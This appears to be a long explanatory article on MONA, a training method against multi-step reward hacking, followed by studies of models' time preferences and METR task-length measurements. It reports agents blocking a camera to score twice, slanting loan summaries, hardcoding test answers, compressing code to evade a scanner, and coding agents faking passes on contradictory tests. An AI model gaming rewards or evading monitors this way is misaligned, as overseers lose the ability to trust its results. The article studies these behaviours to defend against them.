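Two-step episodes are too short to show what happens as the horizon grows, so the third experiment used a toy world called Camera Dropbox, with episodes of up to 50 steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid pushes boxes into a hole, earning +1 for each box and losing 0.01 for every step. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so an agent that plays as intended scores once. A cheating agent first blocks the camera with a box, which lets it score twice.

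Suppose that, from one starting position, the agent needs 10 steps to push the nearest box into the hole. If it blocks the camera first, one box goes in at step 16 and the other at step 28, which ends the episode. These step counts are illustrative, but the rewards are the real ones. The intended route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the hack earns 2 − 0.28 = 1.72. The time penalty is 0.01 per step, so it could cancel the reward for the second box only if the hack took 100 steps longer than the intended route, and an episode has only 50. Whether the hack earns more therefore depends only on the optimisation horizon, which here is a cut-off after a fixed number of steps.

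| Optimisation horizon | Intended route | Hack | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −0.05 | −0.05 | has no reason to choose either |
| 10 steps | 0.90 | −0.10 | pushes in one box |
| 20 steps | 0.90 | 0.80 | pushes in one box |
| 28 steps or more | 0.90 | 1.72 | blocks the camera |

With a 20-step window, the hack already earns a point, but it does so later than the intended route and incurs a larger time penalty. The agent starts using the hack only when the window is long enough to include the second box.

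The agent with a five-step horizon in the table is safe but useless, and approval is meant to fix that. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives +1 for the first box and −1 for every later one. They then set the approval for each state to the total reward that policy would get from there. From the starting position above, a step towards the box leaves nine steps to go, so a one-step agent gets −0.01 plus approval of 0.91, a total of 0.90. A step towards the camera leaves 11 steps to go on the intended route, so the agent gets −0.01 plus 0.89, a total of 0.88. The agent therefore moves towards the box. Blocking the camera brings no extra approval, because the policy used to calculate approval would never score a second box.

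The researchers varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the one-step agent played as intended, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. The gap between the right and wrong move in the example is only 0.02, so even modest noise often reverses their order. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, because it had to rely more on the real rewards. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without cheating. But agents given the noisiest approval cheated more than agents given none.

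Another version varied the number of boxes the agent needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before cheating appeared. A developer could therefore set the horizon slightly shorter than the shortest hack, but in a real task nobody knows how long the shortest hack is.

A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher return. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. For similar reasons, a short-sighted agent could start a long hack because its first steps happened to look good, and then finish it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but the possibility prevented them from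 proving that a short horizon rules out any class of hacks.

They also trained a neural network in this world with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that Google DeepMind released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and played as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%. When MONA training began from a policy that always cheated, the agent unlearned cheating in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch. This shows that MONA changes what training rewards, because an agent trained only from scratch might have avoided cheating simply by never trying it.

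### Approval that looks at results

The ban on looking at outcomes is easy to break by accident. In the loan task, one natural way to rate a summary is to give it to a fixed model and check whether that model makes the right decision. Farquhar and colleagues tried this and the hack reappeared, even though the agent being trained still got credit for only one step and couldn't coordinate with its later self.

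The scoring rules explain why. If the agent writes neutral summaries, the fixed model can be right at most 70% of the time, so the average approval is at most 0.4. If the agent writes warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones, the fixed model picks up the tone without being told to, and approval rises towards 1. The agent doesn't need to see the reward for the second step, because the approval already includes it. A human reader who judged the summary on its merits would have no such reason to prefer the slanted version.

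Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of producing approval by how much the real outcome influences the approval. The safest method is for an overseer to imagine finishing the task personally and approve of actions that would help. This is restrictive because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect the right choice will often be an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. Using a prediction market for the forecast is riskier. Traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary, bet correctly that it will lead to a high reward, and so raise the approval without telling the overseer why. Letting the overseer or the agent play out the rest of the task in a simulator is riskier still. The riskiest method is for the overseer to wait for the real result and score the action by it, which is ordinary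 reinforcement learning.

Most recent work on rewarding agents step by step still optimises over a long horizon. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports that most existing methods calculate the credit for a step by passing rewards for the whole attempt backwards, with a discount. *AttnSR* traces the agent's attention back from its last step to find which earlier steps it drew on, and scales their rewards by the final outcome. These methods are reasonable ways to help an agent learn faster, but they differ from MONA because a step-level reward can train an agent over as long a horizon as a final score does.

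In a discussion of the method, Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, allowed a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the immediate result of each action, because that seems safe and prevents silly mistakes. If the agent is booking a restaurant and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can then approve the click that goes back. Shah also suggested making each step bigger, perhaps 100 clicks. The agent might be somewhat inefficient, but Shah did not expect it to be useless.

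Another reply in that discussion proposed having copies of the agent debate each step in front of a human judge, who would mark down steps nobody could follow, even correct ones. Without such help, a judge could not read a record of trillions of words. The reply conceded that a clever enough agent or a long enough record might still confuse the judge, but argued that the result of a weeks-long task would be even easier to fake than a single step.

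### The performance cost

By design, MONA doesn't maximise the total reward that developers measure, so it will usually earn less of it. Whether this makes the agent worse depends on how well the reward measures what developers want. In the loan task, the ordinary agents' extra reward came entirely from information they weren't supposed to use. In the programming task, the MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better code. However, the researchers built both tasks so that cheating would increase the reward, and neither shows how much performance MONA loses when the reward is accurate.

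Two theorems in the MONA paper limit how much performance an agent can lose by optimising one step at a time. If the approval for each action equals what the best possible policy would go on to earn after it, a one-step agent is optimal. More usefully, if the approval equals what some expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose a chess player would win 60% of games after their usual move in some position and 65% after a different move. An agent with accurate approval plays the different move, and it can improve on the player in the same way at the next position. So MONA can in principle produce agents better than any person available to copy. But both theorems assume that the overseer knows the exact value of every situation the agent could reach, and no overseer of a long office task does.

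MONA gives up strategies whose value people can't foresee. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would have scored it badly, and an agent trained on those ratings would have learned to avoid it. The loss occurs when an agent can see further ahead than its overseer, as in the earlier example of hourly reviews. In Go, it would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well might be a discovery or a hack, and people often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues think giving up both is worthwhile for systems far more capable than people.

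The researchers who proposed MONA do not recommend it for current systems. In January 2025, they judged that a developer could probably still detect reward hacking and patch it before it did catastrophic harm, so they advised better monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures. In their example, an agent trained to make a profit starts sending ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer then uses the scanner as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to a weak antibiotic that leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent would not learn to compress the code, because doing so earns no extra approval, even from an overseer who has never thought about compression.

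Single-step hacks also remain possible. In the programming task, the agent could, in one step, write code that checks for each expected input and returns the stored answer. Some MONA agents did this, and in the final version only the deduction for long code kept it from increasing their reward. A developer therefore has to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in any one of them. For a very capable agent, that could mean very small steps.

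Finally, MONA removes the training incentive for long-range scheming but does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own goals in the middle of a task and takes a step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA training does not reward this, but a model could have learned the habit elsewhere. There is some evidence that models already bring reward hacking with them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models placed in small test worlds scored highly on the visible reward but worse on a hidden safety measure, before any training on the task. The paper suggests that changing how training assigns credit may not be enough. The toy-world experiment in which an agent unlearned a hack under MONA is encouraging, but cheating that a large model has learned across thousands of tasks may be harder to remove.

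### Follow-ups, and the missing test at scale

The most direct follow-up so far, by Heath, replaced perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One small classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended play, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath also re-ran the simpler, table-based version of Camera Dropbox, but used the released data for the comparison between neural networks, so this work did not independently replicate that headline result.

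This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval can work. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most settings had a single run. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, good or bad. Heath still reasonably concludes from the comparison that the hard part of MONA is building an overseer informative enough to train a capable agent.

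Nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on tasks that last hours, or with a current leading model. The language-model experiments had two steps per episode, and the 50-step experiments used a toy grid. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that longer episodes were possible with language models, but that they could not design ones in which hacking was easy to see. Results were inconclusive in a fourth environment with longer episodes, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained that way experimented with collusion, even signalling their limits through opening bids of 0.01 or 0.0001, but they drifted back to honest competition, as the MONA agents did. The core team has since moved on to other work.

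Later research mostly mentions the idea without testing it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves multi-step training to future work, noting that hacking may be worse there. So no one has yet tested at scale whether an agent trained with a short optimisation horizon can do a day-long job as well as one trained on outcomes.

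The problem MONA addresses has become easier to see since January 2025. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents tried to improve a score over a fixed number of steps. The gap between their success on the score and on the real task grew from 26% at 10 steps to 58% at 100, which is some evidence that reward hacking is more than a minor problem. But the agents took these steps after training, so the result doesn't show that a shorter training horizon would have closed the gap.

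Researchers also disagree about whether further experiments would change what developers do. Steven Byrnes rules out MONA mainly because it would probably reduce performance. Another objection, made in early 2025, was that if long-range optimisation visibly goes wrong, developers will shorten the horizon without prompting from safety researchers, and if it goes wrong invisibly, nobody will persuade them to. A defender of the method answered with the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. The program later fails in use, and its developers blame bad luck. If they trained a second agent with MONA, they might find that its code caused fewer faults, even though they had never traced the earlier faults to the horizon. But they would need to know by then how to produce good approval, and a first attempt during a crisis would probably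 do badly.

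## Tests of whether models care about later outcomes

Google DeepMind's experiments with MONA scored agents on their behaviour within an episode. A developer who shortens the optimisation horizon would also want to know how far ahead the trained model looks when it isn't being scored. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking models questions, because that is much faster than observing their behaviour over a week.

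Murphy and co-workers made an early attempt, looking for steering behaviour in fine-tuned language models, and knew of no earlier public test for myopia. They expected these models to look ahead because fine-tuning scores whole answers, while pretraining scores one word at a time. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* describes an attempt to give language models the same kind of test that Krueger and colleagues gave their small learners. A commenter noted that in any test of this kind, a language model can play a far-sighted or a short-sighted character, so its answers may show only which character the prompt suggested. The commenter proposed looking for behaviour that persists across a wide range of prompts, or writing the test in an invented language so that the model has nothing to imitate.

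### Money now or money later

Economists and psychologists measure patience by offering people a smaller sum today or a larger one later. The Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire contains 27 such choices, and the answers give a discount rate k in the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the later sum, D is the delay in days and V is what it is worth today. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days. Someone who finds $11 today exactly as good as $30 in a week has a k of 0.25, so money loses half its value in four days. Someone who is torn between $54 today and $55 in 117 days has a k of 0.00016 and a half-life of 17 years. These are the two ends of the scale. The curve is a hyperbola, which falls quickly at first and then flattens, whereas the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning removes the same fraction at every step.

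Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out the later sum that a model valued as highly as the $1,000. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbola closely, and larger models' answers fitted one better than smaller models' did. They concluded that larger models give considerable weight to the future, because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. For example, if a hyperbola and an exponential curve both halve the value of money at 12 months, the hyperbola leaves 17% of it after five years and the exponential leaves 3%. But the weight given to the future also depends on how fast the curve falls at first, and a hyperbola that halves the value in one month leaves less than 2% after five years. They also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

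Studies disagree about how patient models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, over delays of one month to 50 years. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. So did *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), which gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven leading models in September 2026, 30 times in each condition.

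| Who answered | k | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | about 0.013 | 77 days |
| Language models (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | below 0.005 | more than 200 days |
| Least patient of seven models, median (Ozer and Nti) | 0.006 | 167 days |
| Most patient of the seven, median (Ozer and Nti) | 0.0003 | about 9 years |
| Lowest k the questionnaire can register | 0.00016 | about 17 years |

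Models may have become more patient since 2024, but the studies also used different sums, delays and question formats. If the recent answers reflected what models care about, all seven would have goal horizons extending months or years past any training episode a developer has described. A model with no preference about timing would look the same on this questionnaire as one with a half-life of 20 years.

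There is good reason to doubt that the answers reflect a stable preference. Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine that they were under pressure and then answer again. This wording raised k 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up to a first set of answers. The larger increase would cut a half-life of 1,000 days to 79 days, about the human figure. Ozer and Nti think that models interpret a repeated question as a request for a different answer. In a pilot, Qwen at first always chose to wait for the larger sum, saying that an AI doesn't need money soon and has no feelings about when it arrives. After the experimenter mentioned pressure, it chose the smaller, immediate sum in 21 of the 27 choices.

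Other studies found similar instability. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025), the reasoning models tested chose later payments when the prompt told them to be future-oriented. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices didn't even follow the pattern expected under any ordinary discounting, where waiting becomes more attractive as the reward for it grows.

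Some of the inconsistency comes from weak reasoning about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline after which the money would not count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could arrive in time, but the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely depending on which option was listed first. Of 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases.

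The same study also found that the small model's internal activity represented time spans in order, from seconds to centuries. Adding a particular pattern to that activity more than tripled the relative odds of a long-term answer. Developers might one day be able to read a model's time horizon from its internal activity without asking about it. But the model chose badly in the deadline test despite representing time in order, so this representation is a poor guide to what the model will do.

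### Whether the answers predict conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and their choices were consistent enough that a fitted ranking predicted 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

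Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since adding a plea to do well won 76.8% of comparisons against the same prompt without it. When the prompt offered to fund something harmful, the work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work for which the prompt promised no outcome. So a consequence that comes after the task can change how a model works, but concern for the result and a trained reluctance to help with harmful projects could explain this equally well. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real.

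Ozer and Nti more directly compared what models say with what they do. They asked the seven models what they would do in workplace dilemmas that offered a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. Five of them then worked as coding agents on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An honest agent would fail that test and report the contradiction.

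Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 cheated in 103 of 120, although it had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, even when asked to imagine human impulses. Of two models added later, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts and Kimi K3 in 83 of 120.

In half the attempts, the instructions included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. An agent that cared only about passing the tests would have no reason to respond to it. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6's rate fell from 97% to 75%. The notice made little or no difference to DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. Some models may give weight to what happens after the tests have run, or they may take the notice as a hint about what the user wants. The second explanation has some support, because none of the seven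 models cheated in any of 280 attempts when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. The auditor result also comes partly from unplanned analyses, and the planned test, which pooled the first five models, was not significant after correction.

An agent's behavior doesn't always show whether it cares about later outcomes. Suppose an agent shares a fishery with another and takes so many fish in the first round that few are left later. It may care little about later catches, which would be a myopic disposition, or it may not have worked out that the stock would shrink, which is a limit on ability that a better model would overcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits the two separately in three games about shared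 resources, using a discount factor for how much an agent values later rounds and a probability that it plans only one step ahead. Models' answers to standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how they played, but a description fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. A model's behavior, even in a different task, therefore seems to be a better guide to how it will act than its questionnaire answers.

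### Keeping to a goal over a long run

In a 2025 technical report on goal drift, agents received an investment goal in a simulated stock market and then faced competing goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, mostly kept to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens, while the smaller GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. All the agents drifted to some degree, more often by failing to sell stocks that didn't fit the goal than by buying the wrong ones. Agents drifted more after spending a long time on an intermediate goal.

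More recent agents drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they kept maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits under pressure to do otherwise. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often carried on in the wrong direction. The paper points out that drift has also been a protection, since an agent that can't hold a goal for long can't carry out a long deception. These tests measure how well an agent keeps an assigned goal, which is mostly a matter of ability, so doing well on them is little evidence of a long goal horizon.

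Hägele and colleagues found that the failures they analysed became more erratic as models reasoned for longer, which points to a further problem with questionnaires. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time, so a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model wants to survive. Averaging helps with questions. On science questions, averaging several of o4-mini's attempts reduced the random part of its error in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent working in the real world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

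Hägele and colleagues also split consistent error into two parts, how far the model departs from what training rewarded and how far the reward departs from what its designers wanted. They believed the second part was negligible in their tasks but worried that it would dominate where the reward is badly specified. An agent that reliably games a flawed score over a long task would fail consistently, so their results offer little reassurance about reward hacking.

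### What training on outcomes does to stated goals

If training on outcomes makes models seek power, the tendency might appear during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each answer showed such reasoning.

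After training on example answers, 19 of the 76 answers did, and after training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, 29 did. The developers then trained the model with rewards for outcomes that software can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. The count rose to 35 after 200 steps of this training, then fell to 9 by the end. Those 9 included 6 of the original 19 and 3 new ones. In a larger version of the model, tested only at the beginning and end, the share fell from 36% to 22%.

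This is evidence against a steady rise in power-seeking under outcome reward, at least in the answers of one family of models. The peak is the least reliable figure, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing, compared with 88% at the end. The same model also went through the three kinds of training in sequence, so the study can't separate the effect of outcome reward from the effects of the earlier training. Most importantly for long tasks, the outcome reward was for single written answers, and the comparison didn't vary the time horizon of the training.

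### The comparison that is missing

Isolating the effect of episode length requires comparing models that differ only in that respect. A few studies come close, but they measure how well agents do the task at hand, not whether they care about what happens afterward. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained at horizons labelled 4K to 16K. Agents trained at 4K gave up too soon, and those trained at 16K often kept going too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 rounds of work, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and averaged 23. With eight attempts each, the gap in success could be luck, but the longer runs fit the general pattern. In one failed attempt at another task, the 16K agent wrote a working program, then broke it while fixing a small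 formatting problem. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents trained with a limit of 20 steps learned more slowly than agents with a lower limit and did better only on complex sites.

The closest experiment on how models act towards later outcomes is still the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues gave their tiny learners. In one version, they replaced the selection between learners with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to earn more over the last T moves. The learners did not sacrifice present reward for future reward when T was 1, but sometimes did when T alone was increased.

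Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* proposes a similar test with more capable models, training them on episodes of different lengths and seeing how far ahead they care about outcomes. No published study seems to have done this with language models.

Suppose a developer trains copies of one model to run a simulated shop for 100 days at a time. The copies get the same kind of shop and the same amount of training, and differ only in whether one, ten or all 100 days of later profit count towards each decision. Shortening the runs instead would be simpler, but the copies would then also face different situations.

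The developer then puts every copy in charge of a new shop that stays open for 1,000 days and observes its choices rather than asking about its preferences. On some days the copy can spend $100 on a repair that will save $300 between five and 500 days later. A ten-day copy that pays only when the saving comes within about ten days has a goal horizon that matches its training. If it also pays for savings 500 days away, it cares about later outcomes than any that training rewarded. For long tasks, the most important result is whether the 100-day copies pay for the 500-day savings more often than the ten-day copies do.

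As a control, the developer should also run the test on the starting model, which may have picked up long-term concerns from human writing. After the main test, the developer should tell each copy to maximise profit on day 500. If a ten-day copy now does this well, it had the ability all along but wasn't disposed to use it. The developer should also train several copies separately for each horizon, because chance can decide the outcome, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners. Finally, the developer could check whether the training against beyond-episode goals that Carlsmith describes still works in new situations.

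Such a test would still reveal little about a model that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. In Ozer and Nti's pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had access to earlier conversations, asked the experimenter, "Is this connecting to your reward hacking paper?" More generally, Carlsmith argues that what matters most is how a model acts when it could really escape or seize control, and that nobody can safely stage that. One proposal is to train a model to tell simulated situations from real ones, then use another model to produce simulations that fool it. Another is to be honest with the model and offer it a secure, well-supplied environment where it can pursue whatever it wants, hoping it prefers this to waiting.

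Carlsmith therefore wants the first experiments to use models that don't yet understand they are in training. That may be difficult with language models. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline test, only the leading commercial models reasoned reliably about when money would arrive, and those models are also the most likely to recognise an experiment. A smaller model trained from scratch only on simulated shops would avoid this problem, but it would not have read the human writing from which a language model might pick up long-term goals.

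## Measured growth in task length since 2024

No published study has tracked how far ahead models' goals reach as developers train them on longer work, but the length of the tasks they can finish is much better documented. Since March 2025, METR has charted each model's time horizon, measured in hours of human work. Time horizons have risen very steeply since 2024, though how much the rise means depends on how METR determines the hours.

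### From test results to hours

METR first measures how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's contractors as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needed two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. The contractors don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

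An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the runs, and people review any that look like cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, who reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

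Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how much the log-odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent's odds of success are four to one.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope β of about 0.57, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 64% chance of completing a task of about 70 minutes, a 36% chance at four and a half hours, and about a 26% chance at eight hours.

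The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends more on which tasks it can do than on luck in a given attempt.

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they usually need much less time than the horizon suggests. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one long task, because a thousand people could split the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR tests models after training,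 so a 12-hour horizon doesn't directly measure how long the training episodes were.

METR chose human time as its measure of task length because it strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, as reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the measure. The post suggested that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

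### The figures from 2024 to November 2026

METR has used three sets of tasks. The original had 170. In January 2026, METR replaced it with a set of 228, dropping some tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The November 2026 version adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Released | Model | Original tasks | Tasks from January 2026 |
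|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 9 min (4–18 min) | 5 min (3–10 min) |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min–1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min–1 h 46 min) |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min (44 min–2 h 24 min) | 1 h 41 min (58 min–2 h 50 min) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
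| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (5 h 20 min–66 h) |
| 2026, on the November tasks | GPT-6 Astra | – | about a work week (press reports, no interval) |

The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half between the two columns, although the model was the same. Most of the estimates moved less, and each new one lies inside the old interval for the same model. The intervals are wide enough that GPT-5 could plausibly have had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 on the January tasks.

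The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the least reliable of METR's own. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a curve fit that discourages extreme values. Two days later Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but advised against taking the number literally. The interval extends to 66 hours, though the longest task in the set takes about 30. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so METR's current figures for those models may differ a little.

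METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It published no further points on those tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on METR's site. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. A work week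 is about 40 hours, so progress has been close to the fast end of that forecast, though the tasks have changed.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed with the models and tasks it includes. The last column of the table below shows how much longer tasks would become in a year at each rate.

| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
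|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | leading models, new tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first table allows a rough check of the growth since 2024. Over 21 months, task length rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 144. That is a little over seven doublings, or about one every 88 days.

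Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on the original tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models, so that figure still relied on their old estimates.

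The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days that METR had measured for models since 2024 and shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023. It comes from different tasks, so neither comparison shows whether growth has sped up or slowed down this year. The original chart showed a doubling time of about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives it as four months, which is close to METR's January figure for models since 2023.

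### Doubts about the hours

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The new method also predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than METR's did, on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian tried.

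This affects the measured growth since 2024 less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each AI without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line fit therefore seems to track ability fairly evenly, even though GPT-4o started in the flat stretch, where its successors could have got through the first half hour with little gain in ability. The error seems to be in the number of minutes assigned to each level of ability. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend.

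They also found that repeated runs of the same task were not independent. If they were, all six attempts at a task would give the same result about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. A second or third attempt therefore adds little information, and the effective sample size depends mostly on the number of different tasks. The January set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

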